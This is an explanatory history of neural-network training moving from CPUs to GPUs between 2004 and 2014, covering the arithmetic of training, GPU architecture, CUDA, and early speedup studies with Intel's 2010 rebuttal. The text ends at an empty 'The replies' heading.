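# How Fast Deep Learning Moved from CPUs to GPUs, 2009 to 2014

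## What training a neural network computes, and why graphics chips suit it

Between 2009 and 2014, researchers who trained neural networks switched from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed to draw video games. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights by running through example data repeatedly, which could take weeks on a CPU. The switch took between about one year and about ten, depending on which event one takes as the start and which group of researchers one counts.

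The reason for the change is easier to state, because it comes down to the arithmetic of training.

### The arithmetic of training

A network consists of layers. In the simplest kind, the fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. In the notation of *AdaBatch* (2017), a layer with n inputs and m outputs computes y = Wx + b and then z = f(y), where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, b is a list of m constants, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nearly all the computation is in Wx. Each of the m outputs needs n multiplications and about as many additions, so the layer performs mn "multiply-adds" for each example.

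Researchers usually feed in examples in batches. For a batch of 100, x becomes a matrix X with 100 columns, one per example, and the layer computes the matrix product WX.

Training on one batch begins with the forward pass, which runs the examples through all the layers to produce the network's guesses. A loss function then measures how far the guesses are from the right answers. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the weight update shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams rediscovered backpropagation, the method used for the backward pass, and showed in 1986 that it could train networks of several layers (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).

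The backward pass is matrix multiplication too. Suppose a matrix D holds the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's sums Y. Then DXᵀ gives the gradients of the weights, and WᵀD gives the gradients of the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own backward step. (The raised T means that rows and columns change places.)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a batch of 100 examples, the forward pass takes 1,000 × 1,000 × 100, or 100 million, multiply-adds. Each of the two backward products takes another 100 million, bringing the total to 300 million. More generally, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI found that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass in a deep network with large batches. The first layer needs only one backward product, because there is no layer below it to pass gradients to.

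The other steps take far less computation than the three matrix products, which take 600 million multiplications and additions for the batch. The function f runs 100,000 times, and the weight update takes one multiplication and one addition for each of the million weights. With a batch of one, the matrix products would take a hundredth as many operations, but the update would take just as many as before and make up a quarter of the work.

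A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so a fully connected layer with 4,096 outputs would need more than 600 million weights. A convolutional network (CNN) needs far fewer because it uses small filters, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, and applies the same weights at every position in the image. For example, a layer that applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 to a grid of 32 by 32 positions, with 64 numbers at each, has only 36,864 weights. It uses each weight 1,024 times per image, which takes about 38 million multiply-adds.

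Programmers can also turn the whole convolution into one large matrix multiplication by copying each patch of the image into its own row or column of a matrix. This uses extra memory because neighbouring patches overlap, but according to *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018), the speed of well-tuned multiplication routines generally makes up for it. *Compiler-Level Matrix Multiplication Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019) reports that in AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, the convolutional and fully connected layers took 94.7% of the forward pass's running time on a GPU and 88.7% on a CPU. Since these layers can be computed as matrix multiplications, a chip that multiplies matrices quickly will generally train networks quickly too.

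### How the two chips spend their transistors

Matrix multiplication is simple work for a processor, because each entry of the result can be computed independently using the same sequence of instructions. CPU designers had spent decades on harder programs, which branch constantly and in which each step depends on the one before. Garland and Kirk (Communications of the ACM, 2010) describe the CPU as designed for low latency (the time to finish one task) and the GPU as designed for high throughput (the total work done per second).

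A CPU core uses many transistors that do no arithmetic to keep latency low. It reorders instructions as the program runs, predicts which way a branch will go and starts down that path, and keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. In a paper that Nvidia hosts, Glaskowsky marked the parts of Intel's 731-million-transistor Core i7 that carry out calculations, and they cover only a small part of the chip.

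A GPU has many more cores than a CPU, and they are simpler. Its arithmetic units work in groups that carry out the same instruction on different data, so a group of 32 needs only one control unit, which saves chip area. A CPU relies on caches to cope with slow memory, while a GPU keeps thousands of threads (separate strands of work) active and switches to another when one has to wait for data. The drawbacks are that any single thread runs slowly and that the groups lose efficiency when threads need to do different things. Neither affects graphics, because the chip can compute a screen's millions of pixels independently, and the time taken by any one pixel doesn't matter as long as the whole frame is ready within about 33 milliseconds. Matrix multiplication suits a GPU for the same reasons, since the chip can compute the entries of the result independently and only the total time matters.

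*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), a paper by Intel engineers, gives these specifications for the two chips it compares.

| | Intel Core i7-960 (CPU) | Nvidia GTX 280 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 4 cores | 30 multiprocessors of 8 units each |
| Clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 1.3 GHz |
| Transistors | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion |
| On-chip memory | 8 MB cache shared by all cores, plus smaller caches in each | 16 KB shared memory in each multiprocessor, plus small read-only caches |
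| Peak arithmetic, billions of operations per second | 102 | 311, or 933 with every special unit in use |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 32 GB per second | 141 GB per second |

On paper, the GPU could do arithmetic three to nine times as fast as the CPU. Researchers in 2009 and 2010 reported speedups of up to seventy times, and Intel's engineers disputed such comparisons.

### Getting the numbers to the chip

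Arithmetic units are useful only if data reaches them fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its memory each second, and GPU makers had provided a lot of it because games needed it. In his lecture slides on GPU architecture, Black-Schaffer estimates that a 2008 video game needed 47.5 billion operations and 123 GB of memory traffic per second. A top Intel chip of 2009 could do twice that many operations per second but could move only 32 GB of data in that time.

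Bandwidth also explains why batches matter so much. At its peak rates, a GTX 280 performs 311 billion operations and moves 141 GB per second. For a single example, the same layer of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, with each number stored in four bytes, requires the chip to fetch 4 MB of weights. That takes about 0.028 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.006, so the arithmetic units sit idle most of the time. For a batch of 100, moving the weights, inputs and outputs takes about 0.034 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.64. Real programs fall short of these peaks and have to cut the matrices into tiles that fit the small on-chip memory, but a larger batch still lets the chip do more arithmetic for each number it fetches.

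The link between the computer's main memory and the GPU was a second, tighter bottleneck. A GPU of this kind sat on its own card with its own memory, 1 GB on the GTX 280 that Stanford researchers used, and programs had to copy data there over this link. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, reported that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds on their GPU, of which computation took only 0.5% and copying took the rest.

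The 0.5% cannot be right. The product takes about 2 billion operations, and the card would have had to run at some twenty times its peak speed to finish them in a tenth of a millisecond. The measurement may have counted computing time as copying time, an easy mistake because a program can hand work to a GPU and continue before the GPU has finished. At 364 billion operations per second, the rate Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication on the same model of card, the computation would take about 5.5 milliseconds. Copying would still take up most of the 20 milliseconds.

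To limit transfers to the GPU, Raina and colleagues kept all the weights in its memory throughout training and sent the examples over only occasionally, in large chunks. This suits training because every batch uses the same weights. Even a network with 100 million weights, more than 25 times as many as the largest comparable network they listed from earlier papers, takes up only 400 MB.

### What CUDA changed in 2007

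Until 2007, GPUs were hard to use for work other than graphics. NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming Guide*, dated 23 June 2007, explains why. Programmers could reach the GPU only through a graphics interface, so they had to learn that interface and express their calculation as a drawing task. Their programs could read from any location in the GPU's memory but could not write to arbitrary locations.

CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing general programs for its GPUs, removed both obstacles. It is a small extension of C, which many scientific programmers already knew. The programmer writes an ordinary function for one thread and states how many threads should run it. Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, illustrate this in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (2008) with a loop that multiplies each element of one list by a constant and adds the result to the matching element of another.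 The C version processes the elements one after another. The CUDA version keeps the body of the loop almost the same but gives each element its own thread, and the hardware creates and schedules the threads.

CUBLAS, a library that came with CUDA, mattered at least as much for neural networks. It contained tuned routines for linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that includes matrix multiplication, so researchers didn't have to write their own. Many people also already had the chips. Nvidia had introduced the first design that could run CUDA in November 2006. By 2010, according to Garland and Kirk in Communications of the ACM, it had shipped almost 220 million GPUs that could run CUDA.

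The programmer still had to write explicit commands to move data between the two memories, fit the work to the 16 KB of shared memory, and arrange memory accesses in patterns that the hardware could serve in parallel. Frameworks later took over this work. A framework is a software package that lets researchers define and train a network without writing such low-level code.

### The ImageNet contest, and what counts as moving

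Much of the evidence on who changed hardware, and when, comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). This competition ran every year from 2010 and asked teams to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012, teams received 1.2 million labelled images for training and another 50,000 for checking their progress (ImageNet, 2012). The organisers scored entries on a further 100,000 images, whose labels they withheld.

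The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which none of the five categories an algorithm names matches the image's label. Random guessing would score 99.5%. The organisers allowed five categories because they could afford to label only one object per image, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and it would be unfair to penalise an algorithm for naming the apple first. The organisers also tried a stricter score that allowed one guess, and it ranked the entries in the same order.

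In the history of these years, "moving to GPUs" means training on them. Using a finished network takes much less computation, because each new photograph needs only one forward pass, a third of the arithmetic that training does per example. One pass through the contest's 1.2 million training images takes as much arithmetic as classifying 3.6 million photographs, and training takes many passes. Everyday requests also tend to arrive one at a time, without the large batches that keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy. A team could therefore train on GPUs, run the finished network on ordinary CPUs, and still count as having moved.

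## 2004 to 2008: the first neural networks on graphics cards

A few researchers were training neural networks on graphics cards years before 2009, before CUDA existed. Microsoft filed its first patent application on the idea on 9 December 2003. The inventors were David Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard, and the full version is titled *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*. Four weeks after the first filing, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung of Soongsil University in Seoul submitted a paper about a network that ran on an ATI card. A later Microsoft patent, Siddhartha Puri's *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units*, filed in 2005, cites a 1998 paper by Bohn on using graphics hardware to run a Kohonen map, a kind of neural network that arranges data on a grid.

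Hardly anyone else ran neural networks on graphics cards before 2009, partly because the cards were hard to program for this.

### Disguising a network as a picture

Before CUDA, programmers had to express their computations as drawing tasks, which used two kinds of small program called shaders. A vertex shader works out where the corners of each shape go, and a pixel shader runs once for every pixel inside the shape and computes its colour. Pixel shaders can look up values in textures, which are the images that games wrap around surfaces. A texture is a grid of numbers, so a programmer can fill one with the weights of a neural network.

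Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, ran a neural network on a graphics card to find text in images. For each layer, the program stores the weights W as one texture and the inputs X as another, then draws a rectangle with one row of pixels per output and one column per example in the batch. The vertex shader assigns texture positions to the rectangle's corners, and the card fills in the positions between them, so that the pixel in row i and column j receives row i of W and column j of X. The pixel shader multiplies the two number by number and outputs the sum of the products as the pixel's colour. The finished picture is the matrix product WX. Another drawing adds the constants b and applies the function f, and the card keeps the result as a texture, which is the next layer's input.

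Training also needs the backward pass, for which *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) uses about twenty shaders in all. Some steps were easy, such as transposing a matrix, which a shader does by copying it with the row and column coordinates swapped. Long sums were awkward because the card may draw pixels in any order and no pixel can use another's result from the same drawing, so the programmer had to add in stages. In Puri's example, one drawing adds up each group of four neighbours and the next adds up groups of four of those totals, so 16 numbers take two drawings and a row of 1,000 takes five.

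Every drawing also had a fixed overhead, so Puri rearranged the formulas for the forward and backward passes to need fewer drawings. He tried three ways of writing an "if" statement and found them all slow. To avoid testing whether a filter hung over the edge of an image, he set the card to return zero for any read outside the texture.

### Why Microsoft's researchers tried graphics cards

Simard and Steinkraus worked on handwriting recognition at Microsoft Research, where training a recogniser could take more than three weeks, depending on the language. People had long argued about special hardware for neural networks. In *Artificial Neural Networks on Massively Parallel Computer Hardware*, Seiffert (2002) wrote that some people saw parallel machines as the ultimate solution to slow programs and others saw them as a "silly waste of time".

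Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster". They said the machines were expensive and unreliable, and went out of date within a few years. The machines came with no libraries and little documentation, and their software usually ran only a few algorithms, in an obscure language. Other researchers and customers could not use the results because they did not own the hardware. One of the three authors had seen or taken part in several such failures, with analog chips, FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture) and parallel computers.

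They thought graphics cards avoided these problems because gamers had already paid for them. A high-end card cost $200 to $500, and every PC had a GPU of some kind. Manufacturers replaced their cards often, but the new ones ran existing code faster. The latest upgrade had doubled the speed of the team's program. A network written for a GPU would therefore get faster as cards improved, instead of becoming obsolete with its hardware like one written for a special chip.

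Their answer on software was the weakest. Shader instructions were close to assembly language, the lowest level at which people normally program. Neither Nvidia nor ATI had published how its cache worked, so the team had to guess at the best memory layout, and the program ran well below the speeds the two companies advertised. Old shaders kept running, as the team had promised, but there was little reason to write new ones after CUDA arrived in 2007.

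### What they gained

Oh and Jung reported a 20-fold speedup on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro. Their table lists times of 11.743 for the CPU and 0.530 for the GPU, with no unit. Creating the textures took 0.469 of the GPU's 0.530, or nearly nine-tenths, and the arithmetic took the other 0.061. The speedup is hard to interpret because Oh and Jung named neither the CPU nor the code that ran on it. They also timed only the forward pass of a small network, with 30 units in each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), and did not train anything on the card.

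The 2005 paper measured the training of a network with two fully connected layers on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The team ran it on two graphics cards and on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, Intel's desktop chip. Speedups in the table are relative to the team's own CPU code, compiled to use the Pentium's vector instructions. The team also tried Intel's Math Kernel Library, a package of tuned routines for the CPU.

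| Hidden units | CPU, training examples per second | Intel library | ATI Radeon X800 | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1 | 2.1 (unusable) | 1.3 |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2 | 5.9 (unusable) | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2 | 7.0 (unusable) | 3.3 |

The ATI card was the fastest by far, but the networks it trained made about twice as many errors as those trained on the CPU. It used 24-bit numbers, which are precise to about five decimal digits. Training makes many tiny corrections to each weight, and the card rounded away any correction smaller than roughly a hundred-thousandth of the weight. The Nvidia card used 32-bit numbers and matched the CPU's accuracy.

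The reported speedup of "over 3X" for both training and testing combines results from two cards. The Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast at training the largest network but only 1.4 times as fast at running it once trained. The ATI card, which was precise enough to run a trained network, was 3.4 times as fast at that task.

The comparison between the Nvidia card and the Intel library is more telling. With 200 hidden units, the library was much faster. With 600 the two were equally fast, and with 1,000 the card was 1.5 times as fast. One pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images with the largest network would have taken about 11 minutes with the team's own code, five with the library and a little under three and a half minutes on the card.

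Steinkraus and colleagues updated the weights after every example, which they considered better for handwriting. This meant the card could not benefit from large batches, and memory speed held it back. The link from the computer to the card was also slow, at 1 GB per second. They kept the weights on the card and sent examples over in groups of 1,000, but calculated that the link would still be the bottleneck for networks with fewer than 300 hidden units.

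Convolutional networks came next. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) turned each convolution into one large matrix product, in both the forward and backward passes. Computing these products with a tuned CPU library made training and recognition 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as before, and computing them on a GPU, programmed with pixel shaders, made them 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. Most of the gain thus came from reorganising the arithmetic, and the GPU was about a third faster than the tuned CPU library.

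### Why so few people followed

Small speedups largely explain why few researchers moved to GPUs in these years. In 2005 and 2006, a researcher could make a program two or three times faster by calling a library on the computer they already had. Rewriting the whole program as graphics operations for a GPU brought a further speedup of 1.3 to 1.5 times, and none for small networks. Steinkraus and colleagues argued that GPUs' advantage would grow because they were improving faster than CPUs. They were right, but a researcher who believed them could just as well wait a few years for better cards.

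The speedup from using a GPU was unpredictable. *GPUs surpass computers at repetitive calculations* (Meuth, 2007) put it at between two and 200 times for the family of methods that includes neural networks, though some programs ran slower than on a CPU. Meuth stressed that achieving the gains took skill.

Few people in those years had the skill to move a program to the GPU. Doing so "required a PhD in computer graphics", Buck recalled in 3DTested's *Exclusive Interview*. His group at Stanford struggled to find people who knew both graphics and a science such as molecular dynamics, according to The Next Platform. The Microsoft patent describes the style of programming as "neither obvious nor intuitive". Rolfes, whose 2004 method Gauntt (2010) reviews, even tuned GPU assembly code by hand.

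The small speedups and the difficulty of programming had partly the same cause, because the restrictions that made shaders hard to write also made them slow. A pixel shader had no nearby memory for intermediate results that other pixels could use, which is why programs needed so many repeated drawings. After Nvidia added shared memory to its chips, its signal-processing library ran 20 times as fast as a similar version written through a graphics interface, Buck said in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*, the original of the same conversation. Signal processing is not neural-network training, and Nvidia had every reason to pick a flattering example, but the result suggests that better programming tools would not have been enough without changes to the chips.

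Neural networks had also gone out of fashion after great popularity in the early 1990s. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reported that the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Papers whose titles mentioned support vector machines, a rival method, or Bayesian networks did better than average. Simard and colleagues gave no figures, and they were advocates of neural networks with a grievance. The correlation also doesn't show whether reviewers were prejudiced or the papers were worse. But the same paper reported an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST, the best anyone had achieved, with a simple convolutional network, and even this was evidently not enough to restore the method's reputation.

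Neural networks were out of favour in these years, which certainly reduced the number of people who might have wanted a GPU. Steinkraus and colleagues also judged that graphics cards would not help the methods that were in favour. Before settling on neural networks, they considered support vector machines, decision trees, nearest neighbours and other methods for the GPU, but rejected them because they read memory too often for the amount of computing they did. Programmers did later write fast GPU versions of support vector machines. The early GPU work came from fields where researchers had kept using neural networks, above all document and handwriting recognition. By 2007 there was enough of it for a four-page survey, *A Survey of Neural Computation on Graphics Processing Hardware* (Meuth and Wunsch, 2007).

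People who already used neural networks seem to have stayed on CPUs mainly because the gain from switching was modest and uncertain, and getting it would have required difficult programming. The low standing of neural networks doesn't explain their choice, since they used them anyway. The evidence isn't enough to separate these three factors much further, because all of them began to change at about the same time, after 2006.

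### Ian Buck's route to CUDA

The most lasting consequence of the early work may be the career of Buck, one of its authors. He spent most of a year at Nvidia in 2000 and 2001, then worked on a doctorate at Stanford. According to his curriculum vitae, *Ian Andrew Buck*, he was an intern at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2003, studying how to run handwriting and speech recognition on GPUs. The patent application followed that December.

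At Stanford, Ian Buck was trying to spare other people the shader programming. His language, Brook, described in Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004), *Brook for GPUs*, extended C so that a programmer could state what to do to each element of a collection of data, called a stream. The Brook compiler then produced the graphics code for both Nvidia and ATI cards. Programmers no longer had to deal with triangles and textures, but they still had to fit their algorithms to the few ways the chips could read and write memory.

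A footnote in the 2005 paper gives Buck's address as Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara. He told Tom's Hardware that he joined Nvidia in 2005 to start the CUDA project, but the biography that accompanies *AI Innovators Adopt NVIDIA Vera*, on Nvidia's blog, gives the year as 2004. The project began with Buck and one other engineer. Nvidia could change its chips, and the new hardware allowed them to drop Brook's memory restrictions.

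In his own account, Buck talks mostly about ray tracing (a way of drawing realistic light) and scientific computing, and mentions artificial intelligence as one of several things a faster PC might do, so Nvidia probably did not build CUDA for neural networks. But at Microsoft he had at least seen first-hand how much work a simple network took on a card made for games.

The Soongsil group returned to the subject once the new tools were out, and in December 2008 Jung published *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* with Honghoon Jang and Anjin Park. Their implementation uses CUDA to program the graphics card and OpenMP to divide work among the CPU's cores.

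## 2009 and 2010: speedups of ten to seventy times, and Intel's objection

In 2009 and 2010, groups at Stanford, Lugano, Bonn, Innsbruck and Toronto wrote neural-network programs in CUDA. Most of them reported speedups of ten to 140 times, whereas Microsoft's researchers had achieved about three times with shaders. In June 2010, Intel's engineers objected that a GPU was only 2.5 times as fast as a CPU on average when the code was tuned for both chips. The figures differed mostly because the research groups compared the GPU with the CPU programs they had, while Intel compared it with the best CPU programs its engineers could find or write.

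### Stanford's deep belief networks

Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng worked mainly on deep belief networks, which learn from examples without labels. Researchers train these networks one layer at a time, and each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). An RBM has visible units, which hold data such as the pixels of an image patch, and hidden units, which come to represent patterns in the data. A separate weight connects each visible unit to each hidden unit.

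To train an RBM on a batch of examples, the program computes the hidden units from the data, works backwards from them to a reconstruction of the data, and then computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. It adjusts the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j by the rule

w_ij ← w_ij + η(⟨x_i h_j⟩data − ⟨x_i h_j⟩sample)

where x_i and h_j are the values of the two units, η is a small constant that sets the size of the step, and the angle brackets are averages over the batch. The first average comes from the data and the second from the reconstruction, so the weight grows if the two units are active together more often in the real data. Each of the three computations of units is a matrix product, and so is each of the two tables of averages. That makes five products per batch.

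Other learning methods had gained speed by splitting the examples among several CPU cores or computers and adding up the results. Raina and colleagues thought this would be difficult for RBMs, because the weights change after every small batch and the next batch needs the new weights. They looked instead for work that a chip could do in parallel within a single update.

They first had to limit traffic over the slow link between the computer and the graphics card, so they kept the weights on the card and sent the examples in large chunks. The weights of their largest RBM take up 180 MB and a batch of 192 examples takes up 3 MB, so sending the weights with every batch would have increased the traffic almost sixty-fold. They estimated that grouping the transfers for 25 multiplications of 1,000 by 1,000 matrices would raise the share of time spent on arithmetic from 0.5%, an implausibly low figure,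 to as much as 25%.

Next they split the work to fit the chip. CUDA groups threads into blocks, and each block runs on one of the GTX 280's 30 multiprocessors. Threads in a block can exchange data through the multiprocessor's shared memory, which is about ten times as fast as the card's main memory. For the steps that treat each unit separately, each block handled one example, and each thread in the block handled one unit. A tuned GPU library computed the matrix products.

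The third measure was to order memory accesses so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses. The hardware can then fetch the numbers together, which makes access several times faster. Having far more blocks than multiprocessors also helps, because some block is then always ready to run.

The group compared the GPU with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running Goto BLAS, the faster of two tuned CPU libraries they tried. The times below are for one million examples. The last two columns are calculated from the five matrix products per batch, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation.

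| Visible × hidden units | Weights, millions | CPU, seconds | GPU, seconds | Speedup | CPU, billion operations per second | GPU, billion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 12 | 153 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 | 14 | 228 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 | 3.6 | 261 |

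The largest model took 35 hours on the CPU and 29 minutes on the GPU. Raina and colleagues wanted to train such models on tens of millions of examples, so they called the CPU impractical for this.

They attributed the rising speedup to larger matrices, which give a GPU more work to do in parallel. This fits the two smaller models, where the GPU's rate rose by half, but it explains little of the jump in speedup from 16 to 68 between the model with 4.2 million weights and the one with 36.9 million. The number of weights grew 8.8-fold and GPU time 7.5-fold, but CPU time grew 31-fold. If CPU time had grown only in proportion to the weights, the speedup would have been about 19.

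Most of the 70-fold figure reflects the CPU slowing down as the number of weights grew. Its two 3.16 GHz cores can do at most about 50 billion operations per second. The CPU reached over a quarter of that with 4.2 million weights, but only 7% with 45 million.

The cause is unclear. A later paper from the Lugano group, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), reports smaller speedups for small networks, partly because they fit better into the CPU's cache. But the model with 4.2 million weights takes up 17 MB, too much for the cache of a desktop chip at the time, and a good multiplication library cuts large matrices into tiles that fit in the cache anyway. The problem may be in the code around the library. Using the second core sped up the two smaller models by only 13% and 22% on the CPU, which also suggests that much of the CPU program was not running in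 parallel.

The gains were smaller on the group's other tasks. In one design, each 24 by 24 patch of an image has its own hidden units and small table of weights, and neighbouring patches overlap. This design required many small matrix products instead of a few large ones, so the GPU was only 9.4 times as fast as the CPU on a model with 28 million weights, and 10.1 times as fast on one with 54 million. Raina and colleagues wrote that they had cut the training time of a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. That network had overlapping patches, so the relevant speedup is closer to ten than to seventy.

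They also tried sparse coding, a method that describes each example as a combination of a few patterns from a learned collection. The slow part is choosing the patterns for each example and how much of each to use. The group replaced the usual algorithm for this with one that suited the GPU. Each thread computes the best amount of one pattern while holding the others fixed, and the program then moves all the amounts part of the way towards these values at once. The GPU was 5.2 times as fast as the CPU when about 3% of the patterns were in use and 15.3 times as fast at 10%. The CPU ran a different algorithm in Matlab, so these speedups reflect both the new algorithm and the new chip.

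### A plain network and 114 hours

Many researchers believed that backpropagation alone could not train a plain network with many layers, because the gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers. They instead used convolutional networks, or first trained each layer on unlabelled data, as the Stanford group did. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Lugano (2010) asked whether deep plain networks failed without these methods or just needed more training time.

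They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Microsoft's researchers had used. Before each pass through the 60,000 images, the program rotated, stretched and warped them, so the network almost never saw the same image twice. The best network had 12.1 million weights and five hidden layers, ranging from 2,500 units down to 500. It got 0.35% of the test images wrong, better than the previous record of 0.39% and the 0.40% of Simard's convolutional network. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280.

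The paper gives no CPU time for this network, but the speedups it reports allow an estimate. The GPU ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the CPU and warped the images ten times as fast. Warping took 5% to 15% of the computing time, depending on the size of the network. The CPU would therefore have needed five and a half to six months.

A CPU would have been more practical for someone who didn't need a record result. Networks of up to 12 million weights got below 1% error in less than two hours on the GPU. At a fortieth of the speed, a CPU would have taken about three days to do the same, and months to match the record.

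Cireşan and colleagues used a 2.66 GHz Core 2 Quad as the CPU in their comparison but did not describe the program that ran on it. They wrote that splitting backpropagation among a chip's cores was "not easy" and that vector instructions, which apply one operation to four numbers at once, could give a speedup of at most four times. The CPU program therefore probably used one core, or used the four cores poorly.

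Their method also put an unusual load on memory. They updated the weights after every image, as Steinkraus and colleagues had done in 2005, so the chip had to reread all 48 MB of weights for each image. No desktop CPU could hold that much in its cache. In the main step of the forward pass, the GPU read data at an average of 115 GB per second, four-fifths of its peak, so memory bandwidth mattered more than arithmetic speed. The fastest Intel chip in the 2010 comparison, the Core i7-960, could read 32 GB per second. The GPU would have been about 4.4 times as fast as even a perfect program on that chip.

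### Convolutional networks

Three other groups timed convolutional networks, and their baselines differ enough to explain most of the differences between their results.

Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, wanted to train on high-resolution photographs. They gave each image in a batch its own block of threads. The shared memory could hold only a small part of an image, so they used it as a rolling window. Each step loaded two new rows of pixels, and every number was used 128 times before being discarded, which kept memory from limiting the speed. For one of their largest networks, with four input maps of 512 by 512 pixels, one image took 34.1 milliseconds on the GPU and 3,751.8 on the CPU. At those rates, 10,000 images would take less than six minutes on the GPU and more than ten hours on the CPU.

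Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig at Innsbruck wrote a general GPU library for convolutional networks, described in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2010). They noted that support vector machines already had several parallel implementations, but that nobody had built a complete GPU framework for convolutional networks. Of the three groups, only theirs wrote a CPU version tuned with Intel's own libraries as well as a plain one. Their program worked on one image at a time and handed control back to the CPU after every operation, which slowed it somewhat. Networks trained on the GPU classified images as well as those trained on the CPU, so the rounding errors that had spoiled the results on Microsoft's ATI card in 2005 were no longer a concern.

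Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto, who later wrote the GPU code for AlexNet, put his first CUDA routines on his web page. One implemented a small network with a single convolutional layer for 32-by-32-pixel colour images.

| Group | GPU | CPU and CPU code | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer and Behnke | GTX 285 | Core i7 940, one thread, optimised by the compiler | 95 to 115 |
| Strigl and colleagues | GTX 275 | Core i7 860, plain code and code that used Intel's libraries | 2 to 24 |
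| Krizhevsky | GTX 280 | 2.4 GHz Core 2, a program in C | about 140 |

The cards were similar, and the highest speedups were measured against the least optimized CPU code. Krizhevsky acknowledged that if Intel added convolution to its Math Kernel Library, "the speedup wouldn't be quite as great". Programmers could already use the library for convolution by turning it into a matrix product, as Chellapilla, Puri and Simard had done in 2006.

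Scherer and Behnke's baseline used one of their i7's four cores. If it also didn't use vector instructions, a perfect program could have run 16 times as fast on the same chip, a factor of four from the cores multiplied by a factor of four from the vector instructions. Against that program, their speedup would have been about seven instead of about 110.

### Intel's measurements

Lee and colleagues presented their paper at a computer-architecture conference in France in June 2010. They had collected claims that GPUs were between ten and 1,000 times as fast as CPUs, and they tested these claims on 14 kernels, which are short routines that do most of the computing in larger programs. The kernels came from linear algebra, finance, physics, databases and image processing, and all of them had plenty of work that could be done in parallel. The team tuned most of the kernels for both chips, used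 the best existing code for the rest, and ran each one on a Core i7-960 and a GTX 280.

The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. It was slower on two kernels, sorting and a physics solver, and more than ten times as fast on only one, a collision-detection test that could use the card's special hardware for reading textures. The 2.5 matches the geometric mean of the 14 ratios, which gives less weight to extreme values than the ordinary average, 3.6.

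Two of the kernels matter for neural networks. In matrix multiplication the CPU reached 94 billion operations per second and the GPU 364 billion, a ratio of 3.9. In convolution the CPU processed 1,250 million pixels per second and the GPU 3,500 million, a ratio of 2.8. These ratios are roughly in line with the chips' specifications, as the GPU had three to nine times the CPU's peak arithmetic speed and 4.4 times its memory bandwidth. Lee and colleagues found that kernels limited by memory ran about five times as fast on the GPU, and those limited by arithmetic about three or four times as fast.

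The Intel team gave two main reasons why earlier studies had found much larger speedups. Some had compared a powerful graphics card with a laptop CPU, and many had compared a carefully tuned GPU program with an untuned CPU program. One study of fluid flow, for example, had reported a speedup of 114, which fell to five after the Intel team rewrote the CPU version to use all the cores, apply vector instructions and read memory in a better order. Using all four cores made most kernels three to four times as fast. Splitting the data into pieces that fit in the cache made sorting and searching another three to five times as fast.

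Intel sold CPUs and had an interest in the result, but its team left out the time needed to copy data to and from the card, which favoured the GPU. The team described its GPU figures as an upper bound on the performance of real applications.

### The replies

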